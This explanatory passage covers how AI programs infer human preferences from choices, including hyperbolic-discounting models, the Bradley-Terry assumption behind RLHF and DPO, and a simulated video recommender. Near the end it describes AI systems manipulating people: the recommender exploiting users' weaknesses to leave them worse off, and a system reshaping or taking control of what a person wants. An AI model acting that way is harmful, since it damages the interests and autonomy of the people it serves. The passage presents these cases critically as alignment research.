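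It can still be reasonable to think that Ruth likes research. People judge one another's motives all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not drawn from observation alone, about what others are likely to want and what counts as acting rationally. They call these normative assumptions and think that programs will need some too.

### Modelling temptation and false belief

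*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a program that infers people's preferences from their choices. The paper gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets smoking. Many programs treat irrational behaviour as random noise. Random slips would not go in the same direction every day, so such a program would probably infer that this person values smoking. Evans and colleagues' program can also allow for two specific errors, false beliefs and temptation.

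They model temptation as hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. A reward *d* days away might count for 1/(1 + *d*) of its full value. A person would then take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 counts as $55. But $100 in 30 days counts as $3.23 and $110 in 31 days as $3.44, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

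In the main scenarios, people walk through a grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but it passes a doughnut shop, and she goes in. Beth reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the shop. Suppose doughnuts give each woman 10 units when she eats them and −9 a step later, while the café gives her 4 units when she eats there and another 4 a step later.

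| | Doughnuts | Café |
|---|---|---|
| Total value, without discounting | 10 − 9 = 1 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| From the start (shop 3 steps away, café 5) | 10/4 − 9/5 = 0.70 | 4/6 + 4/7 = 1.24 |
| From the shop door (café 2 steps away) | 10 − 9/2 = 5.50 | 4/3 + 4/4 = 2.33 |
| From the start, taking a longer route (café 7 steps away) | 0.70 | 4/8 + 4/9 = 0.94 |

Alice sets out for the café because she does not foresee that she will change her mind at the door. Beth foresees that she would change hers, so she takes the longer route, which is still worth more to her than the doughnuts.

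The program works backwards from a route to the person who took it.

1. It lists many possible people, who differ in their values, their beliefs, how steeply they discount the future, whether they foresee their own temptations, and how randomly they act.
2. It calculates how likely each of these people would be to take the observed route.
3. It makes a person more probable the more likely she was to take that route. The researchers treated all the people on the list as equally probable at the start.
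4. It adds up the probabilities of all the people who, for example, value the café more than the doughnuts.

These programs usually produce a range of explanations. If Alice knows the area, she probably prefers the café, but not strongly enough to resist the doughnuts. If she might not know the area, she may have wanted doughnuts all along and not realised there was a nearer shop. Beth may have been walking to a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

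Evans and colleagues compared the program with human judges. In one experiment, 120 people first saw two trips that suggested the walker preferred the café. They then rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route, and avoiding it as the best explanation of Beth's. In another experiment, 31 people explained Alice's route and 40 explained Beth's in their own words, without having seen such trips. The program's three leading explanations for each route matched the judges', and false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation in both sets.

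In the last experiment, 50 judges saw someone eat doughnuts twice and go to the café once. The program gave a 59 per cent probability that she preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the judges said that she did. These figures are not directly comparable, because one is a probability and the other is a share of people. The judges' figure also has a margin of error of 7 points, so they may have been evenly divided. But a program that only counted her choices would have inferred that she preferred doughnuts, and many of the judges clearly did not reason that way.

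The experiments suggest that the program reasons about imaginary diners much as people do. The experiments cannot show that the program or the people are right, because there is no fact about what an imaginary diner likes. Evans and colleagues say that researchers need a better standard than human judgement.

### Errors missing from the list

The program can recognise only the errors its designers thought of. It does not allow for misremembered pain, for example, so it would misread the people who chose to repeat the longer cold-water trial. Most of them knew which trial had been longer, and neither trial was tempting. The program would have to attribute their choice to chance or infer that they valued the extra 30 seconds.

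The program can also infer errors where there are none. Suppose Karim plans to go to bed at eleven, but at eleven he sees how a proof might work and decides it is worth a late night. The program may infer that he gave in to temptation, like Tom, who wishes he could stop. It treats people's undiscounted values as their real ones, which seems right for a cigarette that someone regrets. But a woman who decides at the door that she would rather have a doughnut, and is glad of it the next day, has not obviously made a mistake.

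Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that any list of known biases may leave some out. They would rather derive people's errors from the single principle that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. For example, a shopper may always buy the same brand to save herself the trouble of comparing twenty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this principle may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, presumably because someone who always did the opposite of what she wanted would not be using her time and attention sensibly.

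Armstrong and Mindermann had considered similar ideas but thought them extremely difficult to apply. They also objected that explaining biases as useful to our ancestors treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. This objection does not apply if the principle concerns what people themselves want, as in the case of the shopper. That version is a promising normative assumption, though nobody could have derived it from behaviour alone.

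### Comparisons that train language models

Companies that train language models often rely on a simpler planner. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A program called a reward model learns to score answers in a way that predicts these picks, and developers then train the language model to give answers that score highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the standard way to connect scores and picks, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B),

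probability of picking A = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

If the scores are equal, people pick A half the time. They pick it 73 per cent of the time if it is 1 point ahead and 88 per cent of the time if it is 2 points ahead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies this as the binary logit model, which economists use to infer preferences from choices.

The formula assumes that people pick the answer they value more, apart from random mistakes. If they consistently favour answers that sound confident, the reward model will score confidence as something they value, just as a simple program would count smoking as something smokers value. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (2025) explains that developers use the formula for convenience, although its assumptions about people are unrealistic.

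*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes two ways people violate those assumptions. Someone may prefer A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it is clearer, and C to A because it is shorter. No set of scores fits all three preferences. People also differ, and pairwise comparisons cannot reveal what kinds of people made them.

Suppose everyone in one population is indifferent between three answers and picks at random, while in a second population half the people rank the answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. If each person compares only one pair, every pair splits 50–50 in both populations. But any answer would suit the first population, while A would please half of the second and disappoint the rest. Asking people to rank all three answers would distinguish the populations, because B would come first a third of the time in the first and never in the second.

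Scores from pooled comparisons depend on which people developers ask and how the developers combine the answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* therefore warns that these comparisons do not reveal a neutral "human preference".

Newer methods keep much of this model. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) shows that its derivation uses the same Bradley-Terry formula. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) replaces the reward in the formula with the probability that an ideal language model would give each answer. This changes what the scores mean, but the method still assumes that people's choices depart from them only at random.

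Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that the people who compare answers are often judging something other than their own preferences, such as how well each answer follows the instructions. A woman may enjoy a funny answer and still correctly judge that a dull one follows the instructions better. Even if the scores captured her judgements exactly, they would not show which answer gave her more pleasure.

### How much of the reward is pleasure

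Even if researchers solved all these problems and a program learned Karim's reward function exactly, that function would not show how his evenings feel. In the earlier example, he values research at 9 and a film at 6, but pleasure accounts for only 4 of research's 9 and all of the film's 6.

A reward inferred from choices is closer to decision utility than to experienced utility, but the word "reward" makes this easy to forget. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that researchers use it to mean how desirable something is in itself, how useful it is for getting something else, a person's goals, and a biological signal that helps an animal learn. Others interpret it as an amount of pleasure, as Bentham did with utility.

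Whether the difference matters depends on what the program is for. A program meant to respect Karim's preferences should help him with his research, whatever his reasons for preferring it. A program meant to make him happy will also help with the research if it wrongly treats reward as pleasure, although he would enjoy a film more. If it measures pleasure correctly, it will give him Stock's pill, which he does not want. Muehlhauser had this sort of case in mind when he objected to a superintelligent machine that maximises pleasure.

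Even a program that respects preferences may need to know the reasons for them when something new happens. Suppose someone else publishes the proof Karim has been working on. He will be glad to have a copy if he wanted to know the answer, but he would rather not see it if he wanted to find it himself. Either motive could have led him to spend the same evenings on research. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a program without access to people's reasons is unlikely to extend their preferences to new options as they would wish.

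Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. Karim would first judge each evening separately on pleasure, understanding and whatever else matters to him. He would then weigh these judgements against each other as far as he could, and finally act. This model can represent pleasure separately from the other things Karim values, which a single reward cannot. But they acknowledge that a program may not be able to recover the separate judgements from decisions alone. They suggest that it could draw on what language models have learned about words such as "helpful" and "honest" from human writing.

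### Writing the assumptions down

One remedy is to give programs explicit normative assumptions. Gorman and Armstrong's examples include the assumptions that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, that moral values matter more than tastes, and that a program should disregard people's unconscious prejudices. They think a full list would be too long to write by hand, so developers would have to try some assumptions, see what the program inferred, and correct the assumptions.

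A few modest assumptions would help Ruth's friend. If people seldom pursue the opposite of what they want, he can reject one of the three explanations of her evenings. If people usually value what they calmly choose and later endorse, he can often rule out mere habit too. Other assumptions are more contentious, such as that moral values always outrank tastes. Someone who lived by that rule might never spend money on a concert. Writing such assumptions down lets people see and object to them, though it does not make them correct.

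Gorman and Armstrong also warn that a program with information about people's weaknesses can exploit them. They simulated a program that recommends one video a day from a choice of 1,000. Some features of a video, such as its genre, can match the user's preferences, and others, such as cliffhangers, can match her weaknesses. *D* measures how far the video is from matching her preferences, and *E* how far it is from matching her weaknesses. The chance that she watches it to the end is e^−(*D* + *E*), and its value to her, compared with doing something else, is 10 − 100*D*.

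Suppose the first video has a *D* of 0.05 and an *E* of 0.55, and the second has a *D* of 0.15 and an *E* of 0.05. She has a 55 per cent chance of finishing the first, which would be worth 5 to her, and an 82 per cent chance of finishing the second, which would be worth −5. A program built to maximize finished videos will recommend the second.

In the simulation, a program with this goal and full information about its users got them to finish about 77 per cent of the videos, but left them an average of 2.4 units worse off. A program that always picked the video closest to their preferences got them to finish about 46 per cent and left them about 3 units better off. Among the programs that had to learn about their users, one that started with information about their preferences harmed them less than one that started with information about their weaknesses. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that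 it is safer for a program to learn values directly than to learn biases and infer values from behaviour, as Evans and colleagues' program does.

The simulation supports the warning but not a general rule against learning about biases. The users did badly because the program's goal was to get them to finish videos, and a program designed to serve them could use the same knowledge to avoid tempting them. Gorman and Armstrong also decided which features counted as weaknesses. With real viewers, a program would have to determine this itself before it could learn their values directly.

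### Asking people as well

Self-reports can provide some of the information that choices leave out. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because what Ruth says is part of her policy. If she always did the opposite of what she wanted, she would also say that she loved research when she hated it. But her answers become useful if we make the mild assumption that people usually try to tell the truth. A program can then ask her separately what she enjoys and what she would choose, as the researchers did with the medical students.

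Gorman and Armstrong object that people often do not state what they really want. Their example is Netflix, which first relied on customers' ratings but found that what customers watched was more useful for its business. But what is useful to the company may be poor evidence of what its customers value, as with social-media feeds.

Choices and reports also tend to mislead for different reasons. Tom opens puzzles from habit, but he has no habit of telling researchers that he likes them. A man who exaggerates his love of opera in a survey may have nobody to impress when he picks a film at midnight. If someone's choices and reports agree, each is less likely to be misleading. If they disagree, the program should find out why before acting on either.

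### Standards other than preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether AI systems should aim to satisfy preferences at all. They argue that a system should instead meet standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have agreed on. On this view, a good assistant would admit when it is unsure what its user wants and would help the user think through a hard choice without making it for them. It might also refuse to help the user harm someone else. They think developers already use standards somewhat like these when they ask people to judge whether answers are helpful or harmless.

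This proposal better handles the possibility that a system will change what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences through their dealings with AI systems. A system designed only to satisfy preferences could succeed by persuading Karim to prefer films, if films are easier to supply than research problems. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a more extreme danger, in which a program designed to maximise an irrational person's reward does better by taking control of her behaviour. A standard that forbids manipulation would rule out both.

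Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal would not remove the need to learn what people want, since an assistant must have some information about the person it is helping. Sometimes it also needs information about the person's feelings. If Karim asks whether he would enjoy an evening of research more than an evening watching a film, a record of his past choices will probably point to research. A good assistant would ask him how much he enjoyed the last film he saw.
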